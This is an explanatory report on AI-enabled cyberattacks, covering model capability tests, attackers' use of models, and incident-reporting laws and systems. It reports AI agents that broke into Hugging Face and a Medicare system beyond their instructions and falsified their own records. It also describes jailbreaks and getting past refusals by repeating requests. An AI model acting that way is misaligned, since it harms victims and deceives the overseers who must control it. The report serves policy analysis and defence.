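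Defenders matter partly because they limit retries. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. On a defended network, the company might notice one failed attempt and close the entry point. Limiting retries protects a particular company better than it protects companies in general, because an attacker with access to 100 similar networks could try each once and still expect about ten successes.

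The tests may also understate what an attacker could do, since a person can step in when an agent gets stuck. And the models are improving quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, of which there are only six, so these tests can no longer measure the strongest models precisely.

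### Why have investigators not found the strongest models in attacks?

In the cyber cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, never Fable or Mythos. The models they used are less capable, but they can still help with serious attacks. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of AISI's cyber range on average, and an attacker could help it with the rest. GTG-1002 used Claude to break into real organisations in September 2025, before Anthropic had released Opus 4.5.

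Restricted access explains much of the difference. For about three-quarters of that period, an attacker couldn't get access to either kind of model just by signing up. GTG-50020's repeated attempts to access an unreleased Claude model suggest that some attackers wanted one.

Better safeguards probably became more important after Fable 5 returned in July. If they were the main reason attackers used older models, Anthropic's logs should contain cases of attackers trying Fable 5, being blocked and going back to older models. Anthropic says the safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful cyber tasks, but it has not published a count of blocked attackers. Many attackers may never have tried Fable 5, because older models were good enough for break-ins that relied on stolen passwords.

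Some misuse may also have gone undetected. An attacker who asked Fable 5 a few well-disguised questions would be much harder to notice than one who ran a campaign on it for weeks. Anthropic also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that exploit_agent, the system that turned patches into attacks, was connected to several leading models as well as some running locally. So at least one attacker seems to have had access to strong models.

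Restricted access best explains the result for the months before July. For July and August, the evidence doesn't show whether the result was due to safeguards or a lack of interest, and some use may have gone undetected. A similar result after a full year of public access would be much better evidence that the safeguards work.

### How long does restricted access protect anyone?

A provider that restricts its own models can't stop another developer from releasing an open-weight model with similar abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

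The estimate rests mainly on two Chinese models. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the practice networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but worse on The Last Ones. AISI has few practice networks, so it considers the longer gap there weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

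If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, open models would match its first version between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because the improvement in closed models that April was unusually large.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights in late July, shows why a single figure can be misleading. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after a model first did so. But it averaged 17 steps, which puts it closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI also tested it on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Its overall score on the test, which gives credit for partial progress, was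 32%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

Restricted access therefore seems to protect against the hardest exploits for longer than it protects against agents moving through badly secured networks. Unfortunately, most of the published attacks needed only the ability to move through such networks.

Open models are also cheap, and their safeguards are weak. AISI estimates that a full attempt on the practice network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower prices, an attacker could afford to use a model that fails much more often, at least if the victim doesn't notice the failures. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

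### The case for restraint

Mandiant's view, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, is that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, as in earlier years. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of intrusions and by tricking staff over the phone in another 11%. Mandiant did find some AI use inside victims' networks. For example, one password-stealing program looked for AI tools already on the victim's computer and used them to search for files.

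Attackers have also become faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Criminals who break into a network often hand access to another group, which then steals data or demands a ransom. The median time to hand over access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group installing the second group's software during the break-in. A fast attack is therefore weak evidence of AI unless investigators also find signs of an agent.

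The best experiment on how much AI adds to an attacker's ability also found little effect. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial for AISI, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. In it, 157 people, half of them with access to AI, attempted hacking challenges that included three complete attack chains. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical experience, but the estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

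A trial this small could easily have missed a useful effect. If about half the participants completed a challenge, a difference across all 157 people would have to be roughly 16 percentage points to be statistically significant, and a difference among novices alone would have to be larger. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps by giving them the basic knowledge and motivation to continue. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

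The noisy traffic and invented findings of attackers' agents are also reasons for restraint, as is their reliance on old weaknesses.

Those who are more alarmed can reply that this evidence is out of date, since Mandiant's figures cover 2025 and the trial, which ended in January 2026, used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Old weaknesses are not reassuring either if AI lets attackers reach more of the organisations that have them. India's computer emergency team, quoted by Hindustan Times, said that AI had exploited conventional weaknesses "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers".

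### The case for alarm

The clearest change is that defenders have less time to install patches. Researchers using AI can sometimes turn a published flaw into a working attack within a day, as they did with PaperCut in August. India's computer emergency response team now asks organisations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. That is a demanding target for organisations that must first check whether a patch will break something.

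Sometimes attackers can start before there is a patch to install. In October, someone published a video of an attack on PHP, a programming language that many websites use, along with an early copy of the corrected code. Hindustan Times reports that both appeared before the official fix. Hundreds of supposed exploits followed, probably written with AI, but they did not work. Their failure is a reason not to trust AI-written exploits, but defenders still had to spend time testing each one while watching for a real attack.

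Mandiant's most alarming estimate is that the mean time from a patch to exploitation had fallen to minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers on average struck a week before the patch. But a few very early attacks can produce such a mean. If attackers exploit one flaw 58 days before its patch and three others 10 days after theirs, the mean is minus seven days, although defenders had time to patch three of the four. Because the estimate is for 2025, it also doesn't reflect what the more capable agents of 2026 changed.

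Noisy agents are less reassuring when nobody responds in time. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders had been in the network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed. The ARTEX intrusions took three hours, so a defender would have to notice more than 100 times faster to stop them. Noise makes fast detection more likely, but an overnight alert doesn't help a company that has nobody on duty to respond.

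On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies published an open letter calling for stronger defences. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, counted more than 100 signatories. In the letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories wrote that "we have a limited window" and that attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. They asked every organisation to work on its defences as urgently as it would respond to an incident, and asked governments to pay for help for hospitals, water utilities and others with small budgets. TechInformed notes that the letter includes no deadlines, binding requirements or funding amounts.

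The signatories offered no data for their forecast, and several of them sell the AI they want defenders to use. But they see misuse of their own models before anyone else does, so their warning deserves some weight. By mid-November, the evidence supported "widespread" better than "sophisticated". Criminals and suspected spies were using free agent frameworks, but Help Net Security describes tools that can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and adapt to the responses they get.

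The letter does not directly contradict Mandiant, because it was about the months after August 2026 and Mandiant was describing 2025. People who favour restraint can still object to the idea that defenders have a single period to act, ending when open models catch up. Organisations that patch late were already vulnerable, and those that patch promptly will still benefit after that point.

### Does AI help defenders as much?

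Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Over two weeks, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used several leading models to look for unsafe settings in a test copy of their cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. This is encouraging, but AISI has engineers who can tell a real problem from a false alarm, and a small hospital may have nobody who can.

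In the long run, AI might favour defence. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza (2026), expects developers to build these abilities into how they write software, which would make code harder to exploit than ever. But deSouza calls the period before then a "critical window of risk".

Finding a flaw is easier than getting everyone to fix it. When defenders use AI to find more flaws, other people have more patches to install, and attackers can study each patch to learn about the flaw it fixes. Some machines will never get a patch. Hindustan Times reports that most of the French supermarket refrigeration systems that failed in cyberattacks in October were older models that no longer received updates.

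AI seems less able to replace the people who monitor a network. SecurityBrief US reports that leading models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders in a test by Simbian, a security vendor. Simbian may benefit if ordinary models look inadequate, so an independent repeat would be useful. Even so, a defender's agent has a harder requirement to meet than an attacker's, because it has to avoid shutting down legitimate work, while an attacker's agent can fail against most of its targets and still do well.

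Defenders have some advantages. They can often read their own source code and test it without hiding, and AI developers give trusted partners the strongest models months before attackers have anything similar. Organisations with good security staff may therefore gain as much from AI as the people attacking them. For now, those with old systems and few staff probably lose more than they gain.

### Speed, scale, novelty, stealth and damage

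By November 2026, AI had changed how fast attackers work much more than it had changed their methods.

| Aspect | Change due to AI so far | Strongest evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Large | The FBI's finding that some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours | Attackers were already getting faster without AI |
| Scale | Large for single attackers, unclear overall | One hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 online shops and compromised over 100 | Nobody has a reliable count of all attacks |
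| Novelty | Small | Google still finds stolen passwords and unpatched systems behind the intrusions | The zero-day of May 2026 may be an early exception |
| Stealth | None, or slightly worse for attackers | Google and the FBI both describe noisy agents | Investigators are less likely to find quiet attackers |
| Damage | Moderate | The theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean banks | Some of the harm would have happened without AI |

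The grade for stealth is the least certain. Several of the best-documented attackers left their servers open to the internet, so they were probably worse than average at hiding. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt malware until security products stopped detecting it, which would improve stealth if it worked reliably. Google expects agents to become harder to detect as models improve.

The grade for novelty is more certain, because investigators look for new techniques and have good reason to publicise any they find. Even with the six-hour credential theft campaign, Google's researchers emphasised the operation's speed and independence rather than a new hacking technique, according to CyberInsider.

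Damage is hard to assess because the most alarming examples are not always the best established. Anthropic reports that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. It says they also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. The bills for stolen AI access are easier to measure. Help Net Security reports that in Mandiant's worst cases of 2026, these reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. The bills are a loss to the victims and show how valuable AI access has become to thieves, but they don't measure how much more damage AI lets thieves do.

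## Who must report an AI-enabled attack, and to whom?

Laws in Europe and the United States can require both the developer whose model the attacker used and the organisation the attacker broke into to report an AI-enabled attack. The developer's duty depends mostly on how much harm the model did, and the victim's on how serious the break-in was. The victim need not know or mention that AI was involved.

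At least four laws cover developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Victims may have to report attacks under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, or under American securities rules. CIRCIA, a 2022 American law on critical infrastructure, may also cover them, but its reporting rule is not yet in force.

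| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | A yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 |
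| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same definition as California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by the office |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Only what the authorities choose to release |
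| CIRCIA (proposed rule, not in force) | Operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a payment | CISA | Depends on the final rule |
| US securities rules | Companies listed on American exchanges | A material cyber incident | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Securities and Exchange Commission | The filing itself |

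### When must a developer report?

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Regulators presume that companies which follow the code of practice comply with the Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach". The provider has ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

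The five-day category is the most relevant to AI-enabled attacks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights as examples of it. But the Act's own definition of a serious incident lists harms to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, and doesn't mention cyberattacks. A company that has not signed the code could argue that it must report a break-in only if the break-in caused one of those harms. Even for signatories, the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unresolved.

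California's threshold is more precise and much higher. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
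- The developer or user loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

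That condition excludes assisted attacks and probably most semi-autonomous ones. If a gang's agent did $2 billion of damage to a bank while a gang member approved each main step, the model's developer could argue that a human supervised the attack and that SB 53 therefore doesn't require a report. Lawyers could also disagree about what counts as damage. The act includes intangible property but excludes a fall in a company's share value, and it doesn't settle whether a company "loses" trade secrets when a thief copies them.

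New York uses the same definition but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power, so it may be able to clarify some of these terms. The Illinois law also uses California's definition.

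### Jailbreaks and crimes committed with a working model

A jailbreak alone meets none of these thresholds. California's deception category covers a model that deceives its developer, but in a jailbreak a user deceives the model. The European rules apply only when there is some harm or a breach. Even the Fable 5 jailbreak, which led the US government to restrict the model for more than two weeks, would probably not have required a report under any law in the table.

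It is less clear whether a developer must report a crime committed with a model that worked as built. In California, the developer would have to report it only if the harm was catastrophic and the model acted without meaningful supervision. The European code is broader because it can require a report if the model's involvement led to the incident, even if the model did not malfunction.

The code doesn't make clear how much a model must have contributed to an attack before its provider has to report it. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year, and many of their users may never have broken into anything. A provider that reported every account would overwhelm the AI Office with cases in which nobody was harmed, but one that waited for proof of serious harm might miss the chance to help stop some break-ins.

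### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the only case in which officials have publicly said how one of these thresholds applies. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026). A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable.

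Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but less certain conclusion in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the exception for tests was arguably no obstacle, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They considered the requirement of greater catastrophic risk the hardest to meet.

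On 26 August, after Snow had spoken, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had falsified some of their own records, which made the evidence of deception much stronger. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that small falsifications don't materially increase the risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. But Snow answered before the most important evidence came out, so other states shouldn't treat that answer as the last word on the shared definition.

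### What must victims report?

An incident is significant under NIS2 if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The victim must indicate in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, but the directive doesn't require it to determine whether AI was involved. The final report covers the likely cause, so an investigator who found an AI agent's logs could mention them there.

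The American incident-reporting rule for critical infrastructure was still under review at the White House on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, missed its September target for completing the rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

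CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule would cover a substantial incident that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of information". CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to report, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Until the final rule takes effect, CISA can only encourage most of them to report, although federal civilian agencies are already required to.

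On 9 November, CISA also published a more detailed reporting form with questions based on ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which should help the agency connect related attacks. MeriTalk lists questions about malware, hacking techniques, social engineering (deceiving staff) and insider threats, but doesn't mention any about AI.

Listed companies already have to tell investors about material incidents, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so a large company may not have to disclose every break-in. Defence contractors with security clearance must also report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. Privacy laws may add duties if an attacker takes personal data.

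### Would today's laws have covered GTG-1002?

Anthropic would probably not have had to report GTG-1002's espionage to California or New York even if today's laws, including the RAISE Act, had been in force in September 2025. No injuries were reported, and Claude didn't deceive Anthropic. Because the operators approved the main steps of each intrusion, even a billion-dollar theft might not have required a report.

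The European code is more likely to have applied, because Anthropic has signed it and several organisations suffered break-ins. Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the campaign. If the five-day period began when it first linked Claude to a successful break-in, it might have had to file an initial report before it finished investigating. Lawyers could disagree about whether the breaches were serious enough to require a report, and whether the duty applies if none of the victims were in the EU. Anthropic didn't name the victims or their countries.

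The victims' reporting duties would have depended on where they were. A large enough European chemical manufacturer would have had 24 hours to send an early warning if the theft was significant. An American one would have had no general duty to tell CISA, because the CIRCIA rule isn't in force. It would have had to tell investors only if it was listed and the theft was material. Neither report would have shown how much of the work Claude did; Anthropic's could have, but it would have gone to a different authority.

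### Would anyone have had to report the amateur's break-ins?

The amateur whose logs OALABS recovered broke into at least 14 companies, possibly without triggering any mandatory report under the laws in the table. The state laws on AI would not have applied, because he caused nothing close to catastrophic harm. The European code might have applied, but its deadlines start only when a provider learns that its model was involved. The models blocked a few of his requests, but that doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI knew he had broken into anything.

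Once the researchers published the logs, both companies would have had a better reason to report. According to act legal, each could have grouped similar break-ins in one report, provided it met the deadline for the earliest one. But because the attacker used models from both companies, the AI Office might have received two reports about him and counted them as two operations.

Whether a victim must report an attack depends mainly on its size. NIS2 generally leaves out small companies, CIRCIA's proposed rule exempts many of them, and securities rules apply only to listed companies. A small software firm could therefore have its customers' data stolen without being covered by any of the three. Lawyers might also disagree about whether a somewhat larger firm must report, because a theft that doesn't interrupt its services may not count as significant.

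### Would OpenAI have had to report the Medicare breach?

In the Medicare case, OpenAI both developed and operated the agent that broke in. The agent seems to have acted without meaningful supervision, which satisfies one part of California's definition. But it did little damage, and it got around Medicare's controls, not OpenAI's. California decided that the much larger Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, so it would almost certainly have decided the same here.

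If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it no later than 27 August in California and 15 August in New York, because its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. But an earlier report would not necessarily have reached Australia, because SB 53 doesn't require the developer or the state to tell the victim. State officials may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the act doesn't mention foreign governments.

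Whether European rules required a report is more open to dispute. If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August. It could argue that the deadline did not apply because it was testing the agent internally, the victim was in Australia and it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. But the preamble of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) refers to risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which arguably includes testing. The same passage also makes the level of detail in reports proportionate to the risk, which would help OpenAI argue for a brief report.

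None of the reporting laws for victims in the table would have applied to Services Australia. OpenAI may have had no duty to report either, but it could still be liable for the breach. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that when an AI system acts beyond its instructions and carries out an attack, the company that developed or deployed it may be liable, as may the victim.

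### Filings, investigations and fines so far

No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report in California. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential portal for developers and members of the public, and SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. Copies given to lawmakers may also be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

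The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature its first yearly summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether developers had none or failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

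California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He may have grounds to act even if the attack was not reportable, because SB 53 also penalises large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog and campaign group, has made a related allegation, which is not a state finding. It claims that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

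California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but California's act sets no fine if they don't. New York's fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. New York's attorney general will enforce the act, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that private parties cannot sue under it.

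### Which proposals would change the duties?

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its August proposal would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI discover the Medicare breach sooner, but the breach would not have been reportable unless California also changed its definition of a critical safety incident.

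Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, argues that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena go further and want lawmakers to lower the reporting threshold so that reports can arrive before anyone gets hurt.

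Australia's government plans to make AI breach reporting mandatory and create a regulator. These changes might have affected the outcome of the Medicare case more than any American proposal. Michigan and Massachusetts also have bills on frontier AI, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation. California's SB 53 already allows developers to comply by following a federal reporting standard instead, if the state recognises it as equivalent or stricter.

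### What do companies disclose voluntarily?

Most of what the public knows about AI-enabled attacks comes from disclosures that no law in the table required. A mandatory report in California needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement and whether the developer was using the model internally. Anthropic's public account of GTG-1002 described each phase of the attack, the points where people intervened and the mistakes Claude made. The company's later reports also covered crimes far below the state thresholds.

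Companies can also warn victims directly. Anthropic warned organisations affected by the 2025 espionage and, in July 2026, those its own models had breached. A direct warning helps a victim that hasn't noticed an intruder much more than a confidential report to a regulator elsewhere does.

Public disclosure also lets outsiders question a company's account. Soon after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, researchers asked how hard it was to escape the company's test environment, what incentives the agents had and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena collected these questions and noted that a short mandatory report was unlikely to include the answers. OpenAI later allowed METR and Redwood to investigate, and they answered several of the questions in their report.

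OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. According to Mission Local, the investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator with investigative powers would not have to accept these limits.

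Voluntary disclosure also puts companies that publish details of attacks at a disadvantage, because they attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Anthropic's reports on attackers have made Claude's misuse the best documented of any model's, which could easily make Claude look like the model attackers use most.

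## What would a reporting system need in order to track these attacks?

To track AI-enabled attacks, a reporting system has to combine facts that different organisations hold and rarely share. The AI provider has the attacker's prompts and account details but often can't see whether an attack worked. The victim has network logs but usually can't tell whether a person or a model issued the commands. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can see every sign of harm from an AI system.

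Investigators sometimes have the most complete view of an attack. Cisco Talos collected prompt logs that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on attackers' machines. From the logs on one machine, investigators can see how an attacker moved between several companies' models, which no single company could see. But they only get these logs when an attacker is careless or the police seize a computer.

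A reporting system would still need reports from people even if automatic monitoring improved. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered incidents of every kind, so the share for attacks may be different.

### What the existing systems collect

The AI Incident Database groups press articles by incident. Its entry on GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, has 34 reports. They include AI News' *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025) and a cryptocurrency news site's *Anthropic Warns Cyberattack Barriers Have Fallen as AI Capabilities Accelerate* (2025). Both repeat Anthropic's account and add no evidence from a victim. Counting each report as an independent source would badly overstate how well established the case is.

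The OECD's monitor also tracks incidents reported in the media. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, and follows each theme's share of the coverage. If a celebrity deepfake fills the news for a month, the share for cyberattacks falls even if there are just as many attacks. The OECD's separate *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* has 29 criteria and lets countries adapt their response to their own laws. This framework would be more useful than the monitor for tracking attacks if governments collect the information from companies and victims instead of newspapers.

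MITRE's ATLAS project, which covers attacks on AI systems, takes incident reports on a form with 53 fields, the longest among the 12 reporting systems compared in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The survey lists no route by which ATLAS publishes reports, so outsiders can't use them to count attacks.

ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, is public but contains little about AI. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* records GTG-1002 under ordinary techniques such as account discovery, and mentions Claude only in the description of each one. ATT&CK has an entry for obtaining access to AI, but that entry would also cover a spy who used a chatbot to translate an email. It has no entry for agents that link the stages of an attack, so nobody can search ATT&CK for the attacks that agents mostly ran. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is discussing possible changes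 with MITRE.

AI companies also exchange information privately. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and restricts how they may use what they receive. The list does not include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, or DeepSeek, whose models attackers often chose for ARTEX.

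The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result, but it gives no figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, had already noted that details of how the companies use the information-sharing agreement were unclear.

| System | What it collects | Who can file | What it misses |
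|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports of harm or near harm from AI | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Attacks the press never covers, and most technical evidence |
| OECD monitor | News reports of incidents and hazards | People who identify themselves, though most entries come from the news | The same attacks, plus any count independent of press attention |
| MITRE ATLAS | Detailed reports about AI systems | People who identify themselves | A public record |
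| ATT&CK | Attackers' techniques | MITRE compiles it from published reports | How far an agent ran the attack |
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies | Victims, other developers and public totals |

### Why a jailbreak is not quite a software flaw

People who find software flaws usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, give it a limited time to write a patch, and then publish the flaw. If several companies' products share the flaw, a neutral coordinator can tell them all at once. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988.

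This procedure suits jailbreaks fairly well, but they can be harder to fix completely than software flaws. A patch removes a particular mistake from a program, whereas blocking a reported jailbreak may leave close variants working. Anthropic's draft severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, allows for this by letting assessors raise the score of a jailbreak that has no near-term fix. Jailbreaks are easier to deal with in one respect, because a provider can update its safeguards for every customer at once, while a software maker has to wait for customers to install the patch.

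The severity of a jailbreak also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in widely used software. Before the flaw was known, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity scores therefore need a date, and scores given a year apart aren't directly comparable.

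One jailbreak may work on several providers' models. A researcher who reports it to only one provider leaves the others exposed, but may not be allowed to tell them. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic and OpenAI run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons, but require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much better, because researchers don't have to sign an agreement and may tell other affected companies.

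Some companies offer no workable way to report a jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting flaws, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. If fixes do take that much work, Google has a reason to learn about jailbreaks early.

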